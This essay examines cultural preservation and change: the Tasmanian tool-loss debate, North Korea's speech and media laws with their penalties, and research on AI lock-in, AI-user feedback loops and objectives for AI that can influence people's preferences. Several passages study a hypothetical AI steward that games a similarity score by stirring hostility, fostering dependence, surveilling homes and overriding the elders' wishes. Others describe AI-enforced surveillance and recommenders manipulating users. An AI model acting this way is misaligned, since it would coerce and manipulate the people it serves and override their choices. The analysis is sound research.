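Henrich (2004) makes the best-known case, about Tasmania, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had about 4,000 people, whose whole toolkit was about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those plus hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. The archaeological record suggests that the difference arose partly because Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, there were three stone tools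 for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 3,000 years later, after which bone tools disappeared.

Henrich explains the losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few turn out better than the original, and the next generation copies those. The average skill changes in each generation by

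−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another. In a larger population somebody is more likely to surpass the original. Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep a skill going:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For Tasmania, Henrich puts N at about 800, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise the skill. If α is seven times β, the skill needs about 620 learners, fewer than the 800 available, so it survives. At eight times β, it needs about 1,670 and decays. Isolation therefore destroys the hardest skills first, while easier ones can go on improving, as Tasmanian stone tools did. Henrich explicitly denies that the culture as a whole declined. Replying to a critic, Henrich (2006) adds that "skill" was meant to cover knowledge as well as technique, so the argument could extend beyond tools.

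Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. By their reading, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. Tasmanians made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, but Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and performing elaborate funerals, all of which are harder to learn than making bone points. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside other explanations, such as environmental risk, and six of these found no effect of population size.

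They also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the effect disappears if children learn from nobody else. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that very little copying of skilled people is enough to bring the effect back. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so skills decay more slowly but the number of learners needed to keep them stays the same. Henrich and colleagues add that the relevant population is the number of people who share information, which a census doesn't measure. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and the critics' case on that evidence seems stronger to me.

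Other tests gave mixed results. Collard is one of the critics, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, an experiment with paper planes, the planes flew further over the generations when each learner had one earlier maker to learn from, but not when there were two or four. Contact may matter more than population size. In a simulation in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, even sparse populations kept their practices if they adopted things from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them.

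The two sides disagree less about whether such losses happen at all. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025), which Collard co-wrote, describes the loss of useful skills as relatively common, especially in small, isolated groups. The paper models a Neanderthal group that could make campfires only from wildfires, and so could practise only when lightning had started one. Irregular gaps between uses contributed most to the loss of the skill, and the number of experts mattered least. On this account, a community is most likely to lose practices it needs rarely and unpredictably, such as a rite for ending a drought.

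One of their examples is the Inughuit. They repeat the Inughuit's own explanation that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the elders who knew how to make kayaks and bows. This is hard to reconcile with *Introducing the North Water*, which reports that both were already missing by 1817. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* dates the loss of the kayak to a period of isolation and shrinking population, and notes that kayaks required wood, so a shortage of materials may have contributed. Isolation could have contributed to the loss by cutting the Inughuit off from either teachers or wood.

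Something similar happened to the North Island saddleback, a New Zealand songbird. *Conserving avian vocal culture* reports that its song cultures fragmented and became simpler after conservationists moved the birds to island refuges.

Padilla-Iglesias, Gjesfjeld and Vinicius (2020) tested this more directly for words in *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages*, which compared 25 pairs of closely related languages. Languages lost basic words faster, and gained new ones somewhat faster, the further their speakers lived from land inhabited by another culture. Of the five factors they examined, distance had the largest effect on overall change. War with other cultures slowed both losses and gains. They suggest that hostile neighbours talk to each other less, and that people at war may guard their language as a mark of identity. The study covers only basic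 vocabulary and shows only correlations, but it counts against the idea that remoteness keeps a language as it was. It also suggests that a steward scored on words might do better by stirring up hostility towards the neighbours than by moving everyone to a remote island.

In the worked example, these losses would be a fourth source of change that appears when the steward closes the road. If isolation adds 0.1 points of yearly loss, closing the road reduces p only from 0.5% to 0.4%, and the score after 50 years is 82% instead of 86%. If it adds 0.2 points, p stays at 0.5% and closing the road doesn't raise the score.

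A capable steward could get round this. It could record the best net-maker at work and teach every child from the recording, which in Henrich's terms reduces α. It could also make people practise the drought rite every spring, whether or not it had rained. Closing the road would then raise the score again, and the community would depend on the steward to pass on its culture.

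## North Korea's language and culture laws: what enforcement takes

In the worked example, the steward stops outside contact, innovation and dissent completely and with no effort. North Korea's government has tried to suppress all three for decades. Since 2020 it has passed three laws that spell out what officials, employers, teachers and parents must do to keep foreign speech and media out. Accounts from people who have left the country give some idea of how well this works.

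Daily NK, a news outlet in Seoul with sources inside North Korea, obtained the text of two of the laws and published unofficial translations. South Korea's unification ministry told the news agency ASIAPRESS (2023) that it had obtained the same document for one of them, the 2023 language law.

### What the laws forbid

The first law dates from December 2020. Daily NK's *Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Act* (2023) gives the version amended in August 2022. The law bans South Korean films, songs, books and pictures, and sets somewhat lighter penalties for material from other "hostile countries". It also covers homemade recordings with "decadent" content and anything else "not in our own style". Anyone who knows a neighbour watches South Korean films and doesn't report it commits a crime, and parents can be fined if their children offend.

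The second law, from September 2021, deals with young people. State television said it has 45 articles and lists things the young "must not do", Daily NK reported. According to Daily NK's *Breaking the mold*, Article 41 forbids speaking or writing in a style foreign to North Korea, as well as fortune-telling and "impure" publications. The authorities also use it against hairstyles and clothes.

The third law, from January 2023, protects the Pyongyang Cultural Language, the government's name for its standard form of Korean. *The Pyongyang Cultural Language Protection Act* (Daily NK, 2023) calls South Korean speech the "puppet language" and bans its vocabulary, grammar, lettering and intonation. Children may call an older boy *oppa* ("elder brother") even if he isn't a relative, but once they join the youth league, they have to say "comrade". People may not lengthen and raise the end of a phrase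 as South Koreans do, or give their children South Korean-sounding names.

The main penalties in the first and third laws are as follows. The prison terms are all "reform through labour".

| Offence | Usual penalty | Serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Watching or owning South Korean films (2020 law) | 5 to 10 years | 10 years or more |
| Distributing South Korean films or books (2020 law) | Life | Life |
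| Distributing other hostile countries' films (2020 law) | 10 years or more | Life or death |
| Speaking in a South Korean style (2020 law) | Short-term labour | Up to 2 years |
| Speaking in a South Korean style (2023 law) | 6 years or more | Life or death |
| Teaching others to speak that way (2023 law) | 10 years or more | Life or death |
| Using an unapproved foreign loanword (2023 law) | A fine | 3 months or more of labour for repeat offenders |

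The maximum penalty for speaking like a South Korean rose from two years to death within five months. The 2022 amendment had reduced the penalties for films. Before it, viewers faced 5 to 15 years and distributors of South Korean films could face death. Daily NK found no explanation for the reduction, which may matter little because Article 7 still allows the death penalty for bringing in, viewing or distributing banned material.

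### What the authorities have to control

Much of the 2023 law deals with how South Korean words might enter the country. Customs officers must inspect goods for South Korean lettering. Other officials watch the sky for leaflets, and collect and burn labelled rubbish that drifts in by river or sea. People who travel abroad on business must not imitate the speech they heard there. The law also orders closer monitoring of people who often leave work early, so that they have no time to watch South Korean programmes.

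Every phone and computer in North Korea must carry state software that removes South Korean expressions. Employers and neighbourhood units must shame parents whose children pick up the accent. The law also restricts linguistic innovation. Anyone publishing an academic paper or a trademark must first register new terms with language inspectors, and people may not abbreviate the names of institutions "as they please".

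Several articles of these laws apply to the officials who enforce them. Border inspectors must not take bribes to let goods through, and under the 2020 law police must not watch the films they confiscate. An official whose carelessness lets South Korean words into the country gets at least three months of unpaid labour. A government that relies on people to enforce rules like these has to monitor them too, along with whoever does the monitoring.

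Officials search phones and homes. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025) describes a task force, Group 109, that searches houses without warning or warrants and inspects computers, radios and televisions. Daily NK's *North Korea’s law on rejecting reactionary ideology and culture* (2026) adds that smartphones reportedly take a screenshot every five minutes, store it where the owner can't open it, and autocorrect South Korean words. The leader of each neighbourhood unit, which covers 25 to 50 families, has to report how many televisions each household owns.

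Border control is part of the same effort. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea’s Rights Crisis, Not Just Missiles, Needs Global Attention* describes fences and guard posts built since the pandemic, and guards with orders to shoot anyone who tries to leave without permission.

### How much still gets through

OHCHR interviewed 314 victims and witnesses who had left North Korea between January 2014 and May 2025. It concluded that crackdowns on foreign media intensified from 2018 and became harsher from 2020, and that the authorities held public trials and executions to frighten others. Better surveillance technology and greater determination had made it harder to escape punishment with a bribe. Reports suggested that people still consumed banned media.

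Amnesty International's *North Korea* (2026) draws on 25 interviews conducted in 2025 to describe daily life in more detail. Smugglers brought dramas in from China on USB drives. Families with money paid $5,000 to $10,000 to keep a relative out of a labour camp, which is several years' income for most households. Officers hunting for dramas demanded bribes partly because they had to pay their own bosses. One woman said that everyone watched the programmes, including party officials, security agents and police, and that everyone knew it.

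These accounts all describe the period before the laws, because the last of Amnesty's interviewees left in June 2020. They also conflict with part of OHCHR's report, in which escapees said that before the pandemic the authorities gave people caught with foreign media "revolutionary" education and then released them. Amnesty's interviewees described long sentences and executions in the late 2010s. Enforcement may have varied by place, year and how much a family could pay. Amnesty could not independently verify how widely the government uses the death penalty.

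The isolation that the government enforces has made evidence about the years since 2020 harder to get, so it is difficult to measure what isolation has achieved. North Korean arrivals in South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 224 in 2025, according to Amnesty International, and the UN has had no international staff in North Korea since 2020.

When North Korea shut its borders in January 2020, it blocked nearly all the smuggling routes but didn't remove the South Korean material already in the country. Daily NK reported that people watched more of it because they were stuck at home. From 2009 to 2015, the government had concentrated on punishing distributors, apparently having given up on stopping all viewing. The 2020 law reversed that policy.

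*Breaking the mold* reports that young people now avoid South Korean speech in public but use words like *oppa* and *daebak* ("awesome") among friends. If the steward scored a community from recordings of public meetings, it would conclude that such a ban had worked. To get more accurate records, it would have to listen to people at home.

Some drift starts inside the country, as people adapt to the conditions they live in. The same report describes couples who live together without marrying, partly because of economic hardship, and young people who consult fortune-tellers about obstacles in their lives. A government can't prevent these changes by jamming broadcasts.

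Reports from 2026 describe both harsher punishment and continued viewing of foreign videos. In September, *North Korea* (2026), by the civic freedoms tracker Civicus Monitor, reported that the authorities had executed students for watching foreign videos. Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026) says that the UN's special rapporteur on North Korea addressed a General Assembly committee in October after reports of more public executions. That month, Seoul Shinmun's *남조선 드라마 보지 말라더니* (2026) described an army film from about 2023 that was meant to stop soldiers watching foreign videos. The film contained many scenes from South Korean and American dramas, which the South Korean newspaper took as a sign that South Korean entertainment had reached the army.

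The North Korean government disputes such findings. Its foreign ministry accused the UN Secretary-General of following "hostile forces" (Kim, 2026, *North Korea slams UN report on human rights abuses as ‘propaganda’*).

### The state also changes the culture

The stated purpose of the 2020 law is to protect the socialist system from enemies who want to bring it down, and no similarity score caused any of these measures. The government suppresses old customs as readily as new ones, whereas a steward rewarded for resemblance to the past would have protected the dialects and shamanism. The language law bans dialects and difficult words of Chinese origin. OHCHR reports that crackdowns on shamanism have intensified since 2018, when a man received a life sentence for identifying burial sites for religious purposes.

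The government also introduces changes when they suit it. The language law describes the Pyongyang language as having developed to meet "the demands of the current era" and requires research institutions to develop it further. In 2024 the government abandoned its long-held goal of reunification with the South. In September 2026 a state channel showed about seven minutes of Disney's *Frozen II* to teach English (Chung, 2026, *North Korean state TV turns to Disney’s ‘Frozen II’ for English lessons*).

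So North Korea is evidence about how cultural change can be suppressed, but only weak evidence about what a similarity score would lead an AI to do. An AI might also slow change without coercing anybody, which the next section discusses. But if an AI did try to block contact, innovation and dissent, it would face the same practical problems as this government, including finding reliable enforcers.

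### How AI could make control last

An AI inspector would not need bribes to live on, would not secretly enjoy the dramas, and could inspect more. Suppose five million people each used a phone for two hours a day, and each phone took a screenshot every five minutes, for a total of 120 million pictures a day. If each picture took ten seconds to check, the government would need about 42,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and it could not trust all of them. An AI system could check the pictures without those workers.

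*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes a much broader argument about this kind of control. It argues that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper claims only that building such an institution would be feasible, and leaves open how likely anyone is to do it. It also argues that the instability of past governments is poor evidence against this claim, explaining how each of four things that have destabilised states could become less destabilising.

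The first threat to lasting enforcement is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. Outsiders can also weaken a government just by living better than its citizens do. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and South Korean dramas could have a similar effect in the North. A world government would have no outsiders to fear. AGI could make one easier to set up, because rival powers could design AI systems to carry out a compromise between them and give those systems the means to enforce it.

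Ageing and death also bring change, since a new leader may have different views. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that ageing has a small effect. North Korea fits Sandberg's estimate better. Escapees told OHCHR that they had hoped for improvement when Kim Jong Un took over in 2011, but purges began in 2013 and repression increased. An AI ruler would not age, and keeping copies of it in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

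The deaths of ordinary members, though, matter more to a culture than the death of a ruler. The children who replace them don't copy their parents exactly, so a culture can drift even under a ruler who never changes. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that medicine might end ageing for everybody, which would slow this drift. A steward that couldn't end ageing would have to control how children grew up.

New technology and new ways of organising society have also changed people's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect these changes to stop once people have invented every major technology. They could stop sooner if one group, with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

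The last cause is rebellion. A coup succeeds when soldiers or police join it or stand aside. AI soldiers and police would do neither if they reliably shared the government's goals. An uprising without the army's help would fail if the government were powerful enough. This part of the argument applies most directly to North Korea, where officials' private interests leave gaps in enforcement.

The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could, however, be far less intrusive than North Korea. The paper suggests it might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to settle other parts of space. It could let people speak however they liked, which the steward could not do because its reward depends on how people speak. Preserving a culture by similarity score would therefore require much more surveillance than staying in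 power.

### Would an AI institution still change over time?

One objection is that nothing people build stays the same for a million years, and that even a group that intends to keep its values will lose them. Small yearly risks add up. An institution with a one in a thousand chance each year of permanently changing its values would be more likely than not to have changed within 700 years. To have an even chance of keeping its values for a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

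Finnveden and colleagues answer part of this objection with digital error correction. If a computer stores a value in three places, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. More copies reduce the risk further, and the computer can repair damaged copies before errors accumulate. This works well for random hardware faults, but it doesn't help if the same event affects every copy. The paper acknowledges that one meteor could destroy a whole computer, so it proposes storing copies far apart.

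A stored value can stay intact while the system that acts on it changes. An AI has to learn to deal with new situations, and learning might alter what it cares about. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AI's values are similar, new experiences could shift them. The paper proposes several safeguards. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, give it only the facts it needed, and follow its judgment. It could also have many copies with slightly different experience vote.

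Voting removes drift only if the copies drift in different directions. If a new argument persuades all of them, voting won't correct the drift. A fresh copy avoids this until someone explains the new situation to it, and the explanation may contain the same argument. The paper suggests informing several copies in different ways and letting them debate, which should catch some of these cases but might not catch an argument that is convincing however it is presented.

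For such cases, *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more drastic remedy, keeping the AI away from anything that might change its mind. At the extreme, the institution could halt progress in philosophy, and then technological and social progress in general, so that it never met a question its original values couldn't settle. The paper doesn't recommend this, but the reasoning gives an AI guardian a second reason to freeze a culture. Change in the community would lower the similarity score, and it would also force the AI to keep learning, which would put its goals at risk.

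The authors admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal ones. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up all growth and new technology. They are less sure about trillions of years, when alien civilisations or unknown physical events might intervene. All of this assumes that people learn how to give an AI the goals they intend, which the authors say nobody yet knows how to do. If people fail at that and keep building more capable AI, the authors expect that misaligned AI systems might end up in charge, so the failure would be unlikely to restore ordinary human politics.

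They also reverse the argument about small risks. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This is valid, but it assumes that such states exist, which the objection denies. Neither side can test the point, since nobody has observed an institution over a million years. I find the objection fairly convincing for periods that long, but much less so for a few centuries. If an AI controlled a community's speech for 300 years, or about ten generations, its eventual failure would do the community little good.

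An institution can also be stable and still allow some change. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to build one that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. A community could then vote to drop an old rite, and the AI steward would have to accept the result. But the steward would still lose a point on its similarity score for the change, so its designers would have to change the score as well as the rules about who decides.

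## AI systems trained on what people think now

North Korea's government slows cultural change by punishing people, but AI systems could slow it without punishment if people take advice from systems trained on what people already think. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions built to preserve chosen values, whereas a chatbot or personal assistant could slow cultural change even if its developers only want it to be useful.

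AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That experiment moved people away from beliefs they already held, whereas the idea that AI might keep beliefs in place rests mostly on mathematical models and simulations, plus one analysis of real conversations.

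### Learning from people who learn from models

A language model learns from what people write and from how they rate its answers. People read the answers and may adopt some of the opinions in them, and developers train the next version on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs and hold them too confidently for new evidence to change them.

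Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the best week of the year for planting rice. At each step, everyone makes a new but imprecise observation. Each person combines their own observations with the AI's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The AI combines everybody's estimates in the same way and sends out the result. The people don't talk to one another.

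Each person double counts their own earlier estimate, because they treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already includes theirs. They become overconfident, and the AI learns from that overconfidence too.

How far this goes depends on two trust parameters. The first, λ₁, is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and the second, λ₂, is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty in full, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of that. The threshold is

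(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

The left side shows what happens to a piece of evidence on one trip round the loop. The AI passes it to N − 1 people, who each give it a weight of λ₂, and then the AI takes it back from each of them with a weight of λ₁. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the evidence counts about four times as much after one trip and about a thousand times as much after five, while new observations keep arriving at the same rate. Errors in the first few observations therefore outweigh everything people see later.

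Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on the right answer at or below the threshold and has zero probability of doing so above it. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 exceed the threshold. They also ran 15 simulations at each of several values. At 0.9 the group converged on the truth, and at 1.1 every run converged on something false.

People tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that a huge poll may influence someone less than a conversation with a few friends. Their model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people, and the researchers don't know how strongly these would counteract the loop.

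Developers might also be able to reduce the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained a model to account for where evidence came from, so that receiving the same evidence again by another route would not make it more confident. This reduced the amplification in a simulated loop, and the model still responded to new evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give similar answers to open-ended requests, so consulting several AI systems may help less than expected.

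In a second set of simulations, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's beliefs, then the simulated people read the summary and revised their beliefs. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme of the range of opinion. But the same model played everyone, so some of the agreement may reflect its biases.

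This kind of lock-in differs from keeping a culture as it was. On the Ginsburg topic, the simulated people began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to the same extreme view. A score measuring similarity to the starting state would have fallen a long way before it stopped moving. The loop makes beliefs hard to change once the group has agreed, but the group may agree on something few members believed at the start.

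### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models. Their version contained 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects near the root and specific ones at the tips. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random usually belonged to distant branches. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

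They first tested whether diversity fell over time. For these value-laden concepts, it fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

The second test was whether diversity began to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which its developer would have trained on more recent human data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches the researchers could examine. They then followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the bends did not come from different people joining. The estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was just short of significance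 (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it mention the same concept, and someone who stops asking about religion may still hold the same beliefs.

The data may not represent ordinary users either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat contained too many expert users and a lot of automated requests, some of which Qiu and colleagues had filtered out. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months. The user base as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Similar turnover could produce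 a trend in WildChat without the AI having changed anybody's mind. But Hicke and Tomlinson studied what people used the AI for, so their finding doesn't show that opinions are equally stable.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A shared chatbot can pull everyone towards the same view. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper from July 2026, models a different effect, in which a personal assistant can pull each user towards their own past. It simulates 1,000 people, each with an assistant. Each person's values are 60 numbers, 40 for values that matter across the whole society and 20 for those of a local group. The model also contains a set of best values, meaning those that would serve people best under present conditions. These drift a little at every step and sometimes jump.

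At each step, a person's values change in four ways. They drift at random, and they move towards the average of the neighbours' values, towards what the person learns from experience works now, and towards the assistant's picture of them. The assistant then updates its picture by averaging the old one with the person's current values. Because that picture includes the past, the assistant pulls the person's values back towards earlier ones.

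Let w be how fast people learn from experience, a the strength of the assistant's pull, and m the rate at which the assistant updates its picture. If the best values drift steadily, a person ends up behind them by

(1/w) × (1 + a/m)

steps. In the default settings w is 0.05 and both a and m are 0.1, so the person is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Raising a to 0.5 makes it 120. Even then, people's values eventually change as fast as conditions do, but they are always out of date.

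People may not notice the delay. In the model, they use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches their actual values, and the gap between the two depends only on the speed of the drift and on m. A stronger pull doesn't change that gap, but it moves both the person and the assistant further from the best values. The paper calls this a trust trap. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape by hiding any remaining mismatch.

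After a sudden jump, a simulated population with a strong pull was still badly adapted and using its assistants heavily when the run ended. The paper's equations imply that it would recover slowly, although the paper describes it as trapped. If conditions then stayed still, the population would close half of the remaining gap about every 89 steps under the default settings with *a* = 0.5, compared with every 32 steps with *a* = 0.1.

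### Double stagnation and the shape of a society

So far the best values have moved whatever people did. In an extension, laws and institutions partly follow what people currently think. People with outdated values then hold the institutions back, and slower institutions give people less reason to change. The paper calls this double stagnation. If outside forces alone would move conditions at speed v, the eventual speed is

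v / (1 + (k/w) × (1 + a/m))

where k is how readily institutions follow opinion. With k equal to w, society moves at half speed even if the assistants have no influence. At the default settings it moves at a third, and with a at 0.5 it moves at a seventh. A steward scored on similarity would do well in such a society, though nobody in the model is trying to prevent change.

In the basic model, if everybody faces the same conditions, connections between people don't affect how quickly the average person adapts. But when groups face different conditions, influence between them can pull both away from what suits them. If the best value is +1 for one group and −1 for another, both move towards 0 as that influence grows. If assistants hold 10% of people to old values, an evenly connected society follows change about 10% less well. Where a few people have most of the influence, the harm is much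 greater if they are among that 10%.

An assistant that learns only from its user delays change, but the user eventually catches up if conditions stop changing. A developer's fixed principles, by contrast, pull on the user permanently. Suppose the two groups never meet, the developer's principles are at 0, and they shape the assistant's picture as strongly as the user does. At the default settings, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them. Assistants that learn from one another's output could also converge, even if their users had no contact.

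The proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull when the user falls behind and to have the assistant update its picture faster. This requires detecting when the user is behind, which, according to the paper, a real system could do only through indirect signs.

The model treats movement towards the best values as good by definition, which is a harder problem for anyone who wants a culture to survive. The majority's values may serve a minority best in the job market, and then a community that kept its own customs would count as badly adapted. The paper acknowledges that holding people to earlier values could protect them from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights. The model keeps the same 1,000 people throughout, without births or deaths, so it leaves out the change that comes from each new generation. All the paper's results come from equations and simulations, with no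 data from real users.

### Which version of a person should count?

A designer might hope to avoid both stagnation and manipulation by choosing an assistant's objective carefully. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change what a person wants. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person judges the results.

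| Objective | Who judges the results | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can still reward unwanted influence |
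| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still manipulate |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

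Initial reward, which scores an AI by the preferences a person starts with, comes closest to rewarding stasis. The paper's example is *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished plates, but each onion they put in a pot makes them like that job more. A robot trained on the person's initial preference has an incentive to stop them from ever handling an onion, even when doing so would improve the team's score. The paper doesn't run this case as an experiment, but it shows how an AI could block a first experience because of the new taste that might follow.

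Under real-time reward, an AI that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points for the first theory it shows him but gains 100 for each one after that, so its total is positive from the third theory on. Final reward is worse because it never counts Bob's original objection. The paper suggests that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

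Even initial reward doesn't always keep people the same. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI serving his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he was miserable. Or suppose the elders of a community want a road to the city that will change what their children believe. An AI serving the elders' preferences has a reason to build it, but an AI with a similarity score, which rewards keeping beliefs the same, has a reason to refuse.

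The paper proposes ParetoUD, which looks for actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. This avoids harm by any version's standards, but the Bob who rejects conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them disagree about everything the AI could do, so the AI does nothing.

The problem extends beyond these eight formulas. The paper tells a second story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman into exercise that she comes to enjoy. Many people would welcome that influence and object to the influence in Bob's story. An objective based only on the structure has to treat the two alike, so somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate. A designer could face the same problem with a missionary and a local reformer.

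The small examples show that each of the eight objectives goes wrong somewhere, but not how often it would in practice or that every possible objective must fail. The paper also notes that people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it, and suggests that AI might manage equally acceptable compromises.

### Penalising a recommender for changing its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried such a compromise in an earlier study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated a recommender that chose what to show people over a series of visits, and they designed the simulated users so that certain tastes made their choices more predictable. A recommender trained for long-term engagement steered users towards those tastes, because doing so could increase engagement.

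The researchers then defined two kinds of "safe shift". One was no change from the user's initial preferences. The other was the change expected if the user saw random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. These resemble the starting-state and inaction baselines in the work on side effects. The new objective rewarded the recommender for choices that appealed to the user's current preferences and to the preferences the user would have had under each safe shift.

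When the recommender was trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed, the penalty reduced total engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%. Its score rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by users' initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Because the recommender was trained on these same measures, the improvement shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not that users were better off. Penalised training also helped when the researchers had to use 7,500 records of past behaviour to estimate how users changed, which is closer to what a real company could do.

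Carroll and colleagues warn that rewarding closeness to initial preferences alone would produce a system that acts to keep people's preferences static. Adding the second safe shift weakens that incentive, because people's tastes also develop under random recommendations. But, like the inaction baseline, it still penalizes good changes that only the recommender could have caused, and it penalizes any other shift outside its list of safe ones, even a harmless one. The method limits changes in people, unlike the common training method that limits how far a model can move from an earlier version of itself.

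## South Korea's "original form" rule for traditional singing

South Korea's government also tried to protect traditional culture, but it relied on honours and money. Under a 1962 law, it chooses masters of traditional arts and supports them while they perform and teach. For decades it expected them to keep to the *wonhyeong*, or "original form", of their art. The law did not stop anyone else from performing differently, so the system shows how rewarding resemblance affects people who are free to ignore the reward.

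### How resemblance became the rule

Around 1960 the journalist Ye Yonghae wrote newspaper articles about dying arts. Many practitioners came from the lowest ranks of society, and Ye hoped that official honours would make other Koreans respect them. *Aligning tradition and creativity* (Yates-Lu, 2019) describes a debate in those years about whether the arts should change to win back audiences. One music scholar blamed their stagnation on a lack of new pieces about contemporary life. But the view that prevailed was that of Jang Sahun, a member of the state's Cultural Properties Committee, who complained that musicians were drifting away from traditional techniques they had never properly studied.

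Korea copied much of the law's wording from a Japanese law but treated folk customs differently. According to Oh (2025), in *Legal and institutional domestication of the 2003 UNESCO Convention*, Japan only kept records of intangible folk customs, on the grounds that they naturally arise and disappear. Korea designated many of its folk games and rituals as cultural properties, which committed it to protecting them.

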